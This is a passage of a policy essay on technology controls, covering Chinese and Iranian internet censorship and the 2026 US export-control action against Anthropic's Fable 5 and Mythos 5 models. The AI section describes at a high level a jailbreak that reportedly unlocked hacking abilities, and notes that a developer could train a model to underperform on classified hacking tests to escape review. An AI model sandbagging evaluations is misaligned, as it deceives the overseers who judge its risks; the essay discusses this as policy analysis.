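The result may not apply to everyone in China, because most of the students attended an elite university. They may have been unusually curious, or already so well informed that they had less to learn. News also spread slowly between students. If a student read about a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that free VPNs alone would not make most students well informed, but that free VPNs plus encouragement for everyone would.

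### The day Instagram disappeared

People react differently when they lose something they already use. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Roberts and William Hobbs studied how users responded, using posts tagged with a location in mainland China.

After China blocked Instagram in 2014, the number of people there who posted each day fell by almost half. The 53 percent who kept posting must have been using a VPN, and many had just installed one. In a single day, an app called VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. Hobbs and Roberts think people downloaded VPNs millions of times, but this is a rough estimate from app rankings and a small sample of posts.

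The new VPN users could also reach everything else the firewall blocked. Many joined Twitter, mostly to follow singers and actors, but within a couple of days they mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Blocked Wikipedia pages, including those on the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, also got many more views.

So the block exposed many previously uninterested people to political news, while most of the others simply lost Instagram. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic had a similar effect, because people looking for news of the crisis came across other sensitive subjects. A censor can try to avoid this by blocking new services before they become popular, as China has mostly done.

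### What losing Google cost

The firewall also affects people who have no interest in politics. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and withdrew its search service from the mainland. China blocked all Google services on 1 June 2014. In *Shadow of the great firewall*, Zheng and Wang (2020) compared American patents by inventors in China with similar patents by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, before and after the block. Inventors in China began to draw on a narrower range of ideas, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8 percent, or $57,000, relative to the comparison group. Inventors with many collaborators were less affected, probably because they could ask people instead of searching.

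Two other studies looked at Google's 2010 withdrawal from mainland China. Kong, Lin and colleagues, in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, found that affected Chinese firms cited fewer foreign patents and became less efficient at innovating. *Information accessibility and knowledge creation* compared economists at mainland universities with economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and found that the mainlanders' output fell by about 28 percent. Some of that drop may have other causes, since it seems too large for the loss of a search engine when the journals themselves remained available. But all three studies found effects in the same direction.

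The study of economists also only partly fits the idea of a regressive tax. Economists with foreign co-authors lost less, at 20 percent, so connections did help. But the most-cited quarter lost 39.5 percent, twice as much as the least cited. Skilled people may have more to lose from the firewall, even though they can evade it more easily.

The Chinese search engine Baidu gained from the government's censorship rules, which removed its only serious competitor, Google. At the end of 2009, Baidu had 58 percent of the Chinese market and Google had 40 percent.

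### Iran's white lines

Iran has also blocked foreign websites for many years, but it has gone further in deciding who may visit them. Senior officials have long had unfiltered connections, which Iranians call "white internet". Under President Hassan Rouhani (2013–2021), the government gradually extended these to journalists whose names had been sent to the culture ministry. Euronews' *Tehran's tiered internet leaves most Iranians in the dark 82 days on* (2026) quotes one Tehran journalist who has had such a line since 2018 and stayed online through a national shutdown in November 2019. Mansour Beytaf, a former newspaper editor, refused to give his phone number to get one because he considered the privilege discriminatory.

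The white lines later spread to people who defended the government online. An IranWire investigation republished by Iroon describes a man the authorities had detained during the 2022 protests. During Iran's twelve-day war with Israel in 2025, his former interrogator asked him to speak up for Iran online. When he said he had no internet connection, the interrogator offered to whitelist him.

Iran used to let everyone reach any website that wasn't on a banned list, according to ASL19's *From Blackout to Whitelist*. The government can now close the whole foreign internet and reopen it only for people on an approved list. It can do this because the National Information Network keeps Iranian banks, shops, messaging apps and government websites running when the country's links to the outside world are closed, and because government databases connect each SIM card and phone to a person's national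 identity number.

### Two blackouts in 2026

In January 2026 Iran's government cut off the internet for about three weeks while security forces put down nationwide protests, killing many people. Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026) reports that the government also disabled Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's SpaceX. The following month the government approved a ten-year plan that requires the communications ministry to be able to disconnect the country from the outside world in a crisis.

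The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and the foreign internet went down the same day. Traffic fell to 1 percent of normal, according to Index on Censorship (2026). The cut lasted 88 days, until 26 May. Domestic services kept working this time, as did the white lines. When a CBS interviewer asked Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi why he was online when millions of Iranians were not, he answered, "because I'm the voice of Iranians", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

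A paid service called Internet Pro had appeared three days before the war. Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline* reports that buyers had to hold a business licence and pass an identity check, and that only the first 500 applicants could register. The SIM card cost 2,178,000 tomans, about €11. The Supreme National Security Council approved the scheme, which grew during the blackout to cover companies, lawyers, academics and doctors.

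By May, Internet Pro typically gave even these users access to no more than ten foreign platforms, and which ones depended on the user's job. University lecturers could use Google Scholar and academic databases, while doctors could use little besides WhatsApp.

### The price of a gigabyte

Everyone else had to buy an illegal connection or stay offline. For the first week or two of the war hardly any were for sale. Sellers then began to offer "configurations", settings that let a phone reach the open internet through some less obvious route. Imad Payande (2026), in *The price of access*, collected prices for these, and Filterwatch published those for Internet Pro:

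| Connection | Who could get it | Tomans per gigabyte | Euros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White line | Officials, approved journalists, some government supporters | No separate price reported | – |
| Internet Pro, unblocked sites | Vetted businesses and professionals | 8,000 | 0.04 |
| Internet Pro, blocked sites | Vetted businesses and professionals | 40,000 | 0.20 |
| Black market | Anyone who could pay | 400,000–700,000 | 2.00–3.50 |

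Before the war, getting around the filter cost about 10,000 tomans per gigabyte. Payande says the black market charged up to 40 to 50 times as much, although the highest price would make it 70 times. Starlink terminals also became more expensive, selling for as much as $2,000 in Iran, compared with about $550 in neighbouring countries.

Payande's research is based on ten interviews with business owners, technicians and ordinary users, so these figures are only a rough guide to the market. But they match those from Euronews, whose sources were paying about 500,000 tomans a gigabyte. One source, a café owner in Tehran who did not qualify for Internet Pro, spent 15 million tomans (about €75) a month on one gigabyte a day.

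People outside the VPN trade do not know who kept the money Iranians spent on VPNs. Many Iranians believe that the bodies that filter the internet also profit from selling VPNs to get around the filters, and they name the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of the armed forces. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reviewed thousands of Iranian posts on the subject and found estimates of the VPN market's size that differed almost ninefold, with no evidence for either figure. The suspicion has some basis, since Filterwatch reports that at least one company involved in filtering also works in the VPN market.

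### Who bore the losses

Abbas Ashtiani, an official of the national IT guild, estimated that the blackout cost the digital economy about $1 billion in its first 50 days. He also put daily losses at $30–35 million, which would total at least $1.5 billion over 50 days, so one of his figures must be wrong. Beytaf estimated that businesses had lost 16.3 trillion tomans in profits by mid-May. That is €181 million at the official exchange rate, and less than half as much at the rate used in the table above.

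A trade body has reason to give a high figure, especially when it wants something from the government. From the first days of the war, a representative of the computer trade asked the government for separate internet access for online businesses. Internet Pro gave many companies that access. In the American dispute over encryption, software companies had pressed for looser rules that helped everyone, but Iranian companies with a working connection had less reason to demand one for their customers. ASL19 argues that this arrangement lets the government keep the public offline for longer without wrecking the economy.

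People who sold goods through Instagram, WhatsApp and Telegram lost the most. Many had no business licence, so they could not get Internet Pro, and they could not afford black-market prices. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) quotes Solmaz Eikder of Filterwatch, who says that many women in small towns and villages had supported their families by selling dried fruit, food and handmade clothes online. Larger firms suffered too, and the online retailer Digikala laid off staff.

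Other losses can't be measured in money. Families could not reach relatives abroad, and people lost access to independent news while their country was being bombed. Euronews (2026) reported that some people travelled to the Iraqi border to use Iraqi SIM cards and shared hotspots.

### Security, and a president who said he was against it

Iranian officials said they had cut the internet for "security considerations" and to counter "cyber warfare". They faced a real threat. In the first hours of the war, hackers took over a prayer app installed more than 30 million times and used it to urge soldiers to surrender, and two state news agencies went down. Cutting a country's foreign connections can make such attacks harder.

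But security does not explain the whole policy. In January there were protests but no foreign bombing. The spring blackout lasted more than twice as long as the 40 days of fighting that Payande describes. The government also gave open connections to people who would defend it online, which did not make Iran's networks safer.

President Masoud Pezeshkian's spokesperson said that the president opposed the restrictions and that internet access was a right of all citizens, but Pezeshkian chairs the council that approved Internet Pro. Analysts in Iran told Euronews that his opposition was largely symbolic because the supreme leader ranks above him. It may still have had some effect, since Iranian sources say that he ordered the reconnection in May. No election or court ruling forced the government to reconnect anyone.

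### SIM cards and satellites

Reconnection did not restore the internet access people had before January. WhatsApp still failed in late May even with a VPN, and in June users described slower connections and great difficulty reaching Instagram and TikTok, according to Omid Habibinia's *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (2026). The American organisation Freedom House lowered Iran's internet freedom score this year from 13 to 9 out of 100, level with China and Myanmar, according to Radio Farda (2026).

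The government can use the same records to keep a favoured person online or to disconnect a critic. Security agencies began blocking individual SIM cards after the protests of 2022, according to IranWire. Filterwatch (2024) interviewed more than fifty people, including lawyers and activists, who had lost service in what it considered a trial of the method. By August 2026, blocking SIM cards had become one of the authorities' more effective punishments, Fereshteh Ghazi reports in *Iranians Say SIM Card Cutoffs Have Become A Tool To Punish Critics*. People whose SIM cards are blocked can also stop receiving the codes that banks and government websites send by text message.

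Victims often learn what has happened only when they call their phone company. Security agents told one man to delete posts criticising the war with Israel or stay disconnected, according to IranWire. Kian Sharifi of Radio Free Europe reports that others had to post messages supporting the government. Iranian lawyers quoted by Iran International say that only a court can impose a punishment and that no law provides for disconnection, but the practice has continued.

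Public protest has sometimes stopped new laws in Iran. In 2025 the government withdrew a bill against "fake news" after an outcry. But in 2026 lawmakers received another bill to tighten control of the internet, and critics say it resembles an earlier bill that also failed after a controversy, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

Satellites are a more serious problem for the government, because a Starlink terminal doesn't use any Iranian company's network. Possessing one can bring six months to two years in prison, and importing them up to five years. Anyone also convicted of espionage can be sentenced to death. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’* (2026) describes how the authorities jam the signals, send out false GPS positions to slow the setup of new terminals, and use patrols and drones to search for terminals.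 In October Iran summoned the ambassador of Norway, which handles some of Starlink's regulatory filings, to complain.

On 30 September, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab thinks he was mainly trying to scare off buyers, since a power cut would also stop hospitals and water pumps, while a Starlink terminal could run on a battery. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, a senior internet official, has endorsed keeping traders, researchers and journalists connected during future restrictions, so Iran is likely to use tiered access again.

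### Why Iranians evade more than Chinese

About 82 percent of Iranian internet users rely on VPNs, according to a Tehran trade association cited by Payande. In the older Chinese surveys, only 3 to 5 percent of urban residents did. The experience with Instagram in China suggests that people turn to VPNs when they lose a platform they already depend on. China blocked most foreign platforms early, and its own companies built good replacements, but Iran blocked Telegram in 2018 and Instagram in 2022, after tens of millions of people had come to depend on them.

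China's filter works steadily in the background, and almost anyone with some money, skill and patience can get around it. It can discourage most users without identifying them, and half of China's urban internet users had not noticed it. During a blackout in Iran, what people can reach online depends largely on their job and political usefulness. This is more unfair than China's filtering but also much more visible, and it has made many Iranians angry.

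China has also used blackouts. After deadly riots in Ürümqi in July 2009, it cut off nearly all outside internet access in Xinjiang, a region of about 20 million people where most of China's Uyghurs live. The blackout lasted about ten months, more than three times as long as Iran's in the spring of 2026.

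## United States controls on frontier AI models in 2026

In June 2026 a United States government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable AI models worldwide. Both were back within three weeks, and people could use weaker models in the meantime, so the disruption was far smaller than that of the Iranian blackout that had ended in May. But officials acted almost without warning, gave few reasons and decided which organisations would regain access first.

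### A voluntary scheme

The government was mainly worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic announced that an early version of its Mythos model could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It gave the model to 50 organisations so they could repair their software. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that when Anthropic wanted to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. The NSA kept using Mythos throughout, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

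On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary review. A developer could let the government test a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and officials would help choose those partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director of the NSA would use a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the scheme covered.

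Trump's order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing for the release of AI models, and it created no rights enforceable in court. Ordinary people stood to gain something because it directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the new models where appropriate.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defending their software.

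Three days later, on a Friday evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company, barring foreign nationals from using either model without a government licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company complained that he had given no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

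A company that asked every customer for a passport could have obeyed the letter and kept its American users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check nationality. If such checks become normal, a future ban on use by foreigners would disrupt Americans much less, and fewer voters would have a reason to object.

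### The disputed jailbreak

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave users of Fable the full hacking abilities of Mythos. They blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, alleging that the company had brushed off their concerns and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

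A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this. The source told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials had phoned without giving any details and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, since a company can be willing to repair a product but refuse to withdraw it, and officials may have cared mostly about that refusal.

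The disagreement over what the jailbreak could do matters more. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, foreign spies could have got the same help elsewhere.

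Anthropic was judging its own product with a great deal of money at stake, but its claim is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could rerun the test. The government's claims are harder to check. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's AI testing unit, CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

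Strong safeguards can still fail, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. On the public evidence, however, this jailbreak looks too minor to justify withdrawing the model, though officials may have known more than they disclosed. Even so, a ban by nationality was an odd response, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well.

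### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

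The stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The rule Lutnick cited covers that risk for a list of named countries, but he applied it to every foreign national, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence.

A more basic difficulty is that using an AI model may not be an export. As the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. But the foreigner has to receive the technology itself, such as a program's source code. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Even the 1990s restrictions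 on encryption applied to the programs themselves.

The Commerce Department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

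The government's best reply is probably *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Access to a model therefore leaks some of the technology. However, the same export rules exempt finished programs from the ban on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished version. The law seems to be against the government here, but the question is new and a court could disagree.

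### Who got access back first

On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models.

| Who | What they regained | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved US organisations and their foreign staff | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| The public, in the United States and abroad | Fable 5 | 1 July |
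| Anthropic's other security partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion on 30 June |

The version with fewer safeguards came back first because officials trusted a list of known users more than the safeguards. That is reasonable as security policy, and many of the approved organisations run infrastructure that everyone depends on, but it also makes access tiered. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

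Foreigners had less influence over the timing, even when they were allies working on the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was still evaluating the two models when it lost access to them.

In June, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops more of programmers' harmless requests. The company promised the government early access to future models, quick warnings about new jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government research. It did not describe these promises as conditions, but Lutnick had cited a similar commitment when he began to relax the controls. A small developer would struggle to offer as much. If such help becomes a normal requirement for a smooth release, it will protect the largest companies from competition, much as the cap on master printers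 protected the London Stationers.

### Who could object

The ban took effect without a public hearing, and no independent appeal could have lifted it quickly. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as Commerce, so it gets a wider review than a ban does.

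Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and whether he had skipped the public notice and consultation that the export law requires for emerging technologies.

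On 23 June, one customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his legal powers. Legion is a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada. The controls ended a week later, before any reported ruling, so most of what Legion wanted the judge to undo was already gone. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case had also faded after the government relaxed its rules.

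Anthropic had the most to complain about, but it obeyed the letter and did not join the suit. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and it relies heavily on federal contracts. Bove points out that open conflict with the administration could have endangered the share sale.

Anthropic was already suing the government because the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some observers therefore suspected that the export ban was a punishment. Other companies' models stayed on sale although, by Anthropic's tests, they could do the same things. If those tests were right, the government enforced its controls selectively, whatever its motive. But it soon held back OpenAI too, and it lifted the ban within three weeks,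 which makes punishment seem less likely.

### How much an episode of 18 days can show

Nobody seems to have measured the harm the shutdown caused. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but plaintiffs have every reason to describe harm in the strongest terms. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so few people can have come to depend on it, and they could go back to whatever they had used the week before. A ban on a model that hospitals or small businesses had built into their work for a year would do far more harm.

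The benefit is just as uncertain. The ban may have stopped a foreign intelligence service from using Fable to prepare an attack, but it is also possible that no such service was trying to.

One cabinet secretary was able to get a leading AI product withdrawn worldwide in an evening. The episode can't show what lasting controls would do, because most of the damage in the earlier cases took years to appear. The drug lag became clear about a decade after the 1962 amendments, and the export-grade encryption of the 1990s still endangered websites in 2016.

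The quick ending is also weak evidence of restraint, because Anthropic is one of the most valuable private companies in the world and its technical staff were soon in Washington for meetings. A start-up with twenty employees might have waited much longer or gone out of business.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

The letter to Anthropic changed what other companies could expect. Kessler told Congress that those companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June order, although that route was still supposed to be voluntary.

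OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Users waited at least twelve days. Because OpenAI had agreed to a request, there was no order for anyone to challenge.

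On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

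Some of the secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the hacking tests in advance could train a model to do badly on them and so escape review. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that only the framework's tests and thresholds are classified. There is no obvious security reason to hide who makes the decisions, how long they may take or how a company can object.

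The framework leaves out *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Trump's advisers told companies that they would not test these models for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The exemption benefits Meta and Nvidia, which favour open models, as well as hobbyists and small firms that use them. But it leaves a large gap in the security argument, because Chinese companies already release open-weight models that rival Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, and no American official can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

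The June order puts the government in the best position. It can have a new model to itself for up to a month, and the NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign computers, decides which models need review. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it was responsible for both making bombs and protecting people from radiation.

### The critics

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without asking Congress. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries about what a president could do with the same power. There are no public rules for choosing trusted partners, so in the group's hypothetical example, the Republican National Committee could get a new model before an election while the Democrats went without. There is no evidence that anything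 like this has happened.

Conservatives have also complained, though less sharply. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, the two Republicans who signed the letter of 18 June, wanted clear standards that developers could rely on. At the July hearing, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the export bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. The bureau had requested $301 million, up from $122 million.

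Other critics think the controls are too weak. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues that, judging by leaks to the press, the framework ignores many of the main AI safety concerns. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided Congress creates a fair and open process based on technical facts.

Kessler answered the demands for clearer rules by saying that more regulation does not mean more national security. He has a point about speed, since a public rule can take months to write, while a dangerous hacking tool can spread in hours. But officials can act quickly under an emergency power and still be required to publish their reasons afterwards and defend them before a judge.

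### The bills before Congress

On 23 July Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to models above a public threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a measure of computing power (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that number, and 10,000 such chips would take about four months, so the bill would cover almost no one. A developer could work out in advance whether it was covered, which it can't do under the NSA's classified test. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

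The bill would require large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report safety incidents to the government, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. The very largest developers would also have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. These requirements would let outsiders see much more than they can now, although auditors may go easy on companies that pay them. The bill would also set uniform national standards, so people in states with stricter AI laws could lose some protection. Publishing rules would not by itself stop the Commerce Department from sending another private letter under export law.

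Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had also signed the June letter, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would give emergency shutdowns a clear legal basis and limit them to extreme dangers, and the jailbreak in Fable probably would not have qualified. One cabinet member would still make the final decision. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for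 Congress to overrule the President.

Neither bill has made much visible progress. In mid-September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). At the end of that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. He still opposed legislation, and Congress was at an impasse, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

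## What the cases share, where they differ and what larger samples show

The United States lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, while the Catholic Church kept its Index for four centuries. Such cases are too different for an average to mean much, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Who decided | Who was exempt | Who paid, and who gained | Could people contest it? | How it ended |
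| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printing and banned books | Crown and Parliament; the Church and Catholic rulers | Readers with written permission | Paid: readers, authors, journeymen. Gained: the Stationers, approved printers | In England, through Parliament; elsewhere barely | English licensing lapsed in 1695; the Index ended in 1966 |
| Atomic energy | Congress; treaty members | The US government; five nuclear powers | Paid: miners, downwinders, patients. Gained: weapons programmes; everyone, if fewer states got the bomb | They lost in court, but Congress later paid some of them | Partly loosened from 1954; the treaty is still in force |
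| Prohibition | Congress and the states | Home stocks, medicine, religious wine, home-fermented fruit juice | Paid: poor drinkers, people the police targeted. Gained: infants, bootleggers | Yes, mainly by voting | Repeal in 1933 |
| Drug approval | Congress and the FDA | Some older drugs; the armed forces, from one consent rule | Paid: patients waiting for good drugs. Gained: patients spared bad ones, some manufacturers | Yes, if well organised | Still in force |
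| Encryption exports | Officials advised by the NSA | Americans at home; many foreign banks | Paid: foreign users, small developers. Gained: the NSA, foreign competitors | Partly, in court and through Congress | Mostly dropped in 2000 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nearly all governments, by treaty | Essential uses, for a time | Paid: Americans with asthma. Gained: almost everyone | Governments could; patients had little say | Production for most uses has ended; the treaty continues |
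| Internet in China and Iran | Ministries and security bodies | Officials and approved professionals | Paid: ordinary users, small traders. Gained: rulers, Baidu, sellers of illegal access | Rarely, through public anger | Still in force |
| Frontier AI models | The Commerce Secretary | Approved organisations | Paid: customers, especially abroad. Gained: unclear | One lawsuit, which events overtook | Lifted after 18 days; a voluntary scheme remains |

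The ozone phase-out comes closest to being benign. Drug approval is probably benign for most patients, though less clearly for those with rare diseases. Prohibition's record is better on whether people could end it than on whether it left them better off. Internet control in China and Iran fails both tests, as did uranium mining and bomb testing while they were going on. The AI controls of 2026 are too recent to judge.

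### Exemptions

Governments usually kept whatever technology gave them power over others, and democracies did this as readily as dictatorships. The five nuclear powers kept their bombs, American agencies kept strong encryption, Iranian officials stayed online, and the NSA went on using Mythos.

The ozone treaty is the main exception. It has no general exemption for armed forces, probably because a stock of refrigerant has little military use. Prohibition's exemptions mostly benefited people who had alcohol stored at home, could get a doctor's prescription or used wine in religious services, and the drug laws made only a narrow exception for the military. A technology's usefulness to the state therefore seems to predict exemptions better than the type of government does.

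### What licences cost, and what they buy

In most of the cases, the controls created rents, though not always for the businesses one would expect. The Stationers and the makers of colchicine profited because the rules kept competitors out. The encryption controls excluded American competitors, so the profits went to foreign firms.

Brazil's protected computer industry shows how large such costs can be. In 1977 its military government began reserving the market for small computers for Brazilian companies. Foreign firms such as IBM could still make mainframes there, but not microcomputers. *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993) uses newspaper price lists for 513 Brazilian models from 1984 to 1992 to estimate how much each feature, such as memory or a hard disk, added to the price. It uses these estimates to compare Brazilian machines with equivalent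 American ones.

Brazilian computers improved quickly but stayed three to five years behind. Luzio and Greenstein give the price gap as 70 to 100 percent, but their yearly figures imply that it shrank from 87 percent in 1984 to 27 percent in 1988. The published version of their paper (1995) puts the loss to buyers at nearly 20 percent of what the country spent on microcomputers, while the earlier version put it at a third.

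Much of that money probably went to waste rather than profit, because computer makers had to buy Brazilian components, some of which cost two to five times the world price. But Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970 1990*, credits the policy with developing local technical skills and limiting the influence of multinationals for more than a decade. Both assessments can be right, since a country can learn to make computers and still pay too much to do so.

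The policy ended through an election. Fernando Collor, who had promised during his campaign to dismantle the protection, became president in 1990. Dollar prices had been falling by 4.6 percent a quarter, and then fell by 15 percent a quarter. Changes in the exchange rate exaggerate the difference, but prices also fell faster in inflation-adjusted Brazilian currency. Several Brazilian manufacturers declined rapidly, and many engineers lost their jobs.

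Brazil is one country, and its government was trying to build an industry rather than improve safety. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) is a much larger study of whether licensing in general protects the public. It counted the official steps needed to open an ordinary small company in 85 countries in 1999. Canada required two steps, which took two days, while Mozambique required 19, which took at least 149 working days. The average was about ten steps and 47 working days, with fees equal to 47 percent of a typical person's yearly income.

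The study tested three theories. If governments screen new firms to protect the public, countries with more steps should have better products and less pollution. If established firms have shaped the rules to benefit themselves, those countries should have less competition. If officials create permits to collect bribes for granting them (the *tollbooth* theory), those countries should have more corruption.

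The evidence best fit the tollbooth theory. Among countries with similar incomes, those that required more steps had noticeably more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but no better record on quality or pollution. Ten fewer steps went with an improvement in corruption scores about as large as the gap between Italy and France. Governments that were more democratic or had more limits on their power also required fewer steps, on five of six measures.

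These are correlations from a single year, and they may not all reflect effects of the paperwork. Countries with more steps also had more deaths from intestinal infections, even after adjusting for income. Company paperwork is very unlikely to cause such deaths, so some unmeasured weakness of government probably explains part of that link, and perhaps part of the link with corruption too. Djankov and colleagues acknowledge that such differences between countries could affect their results, though they found the same general pattern after allowing for press freedom and the quality of courts.

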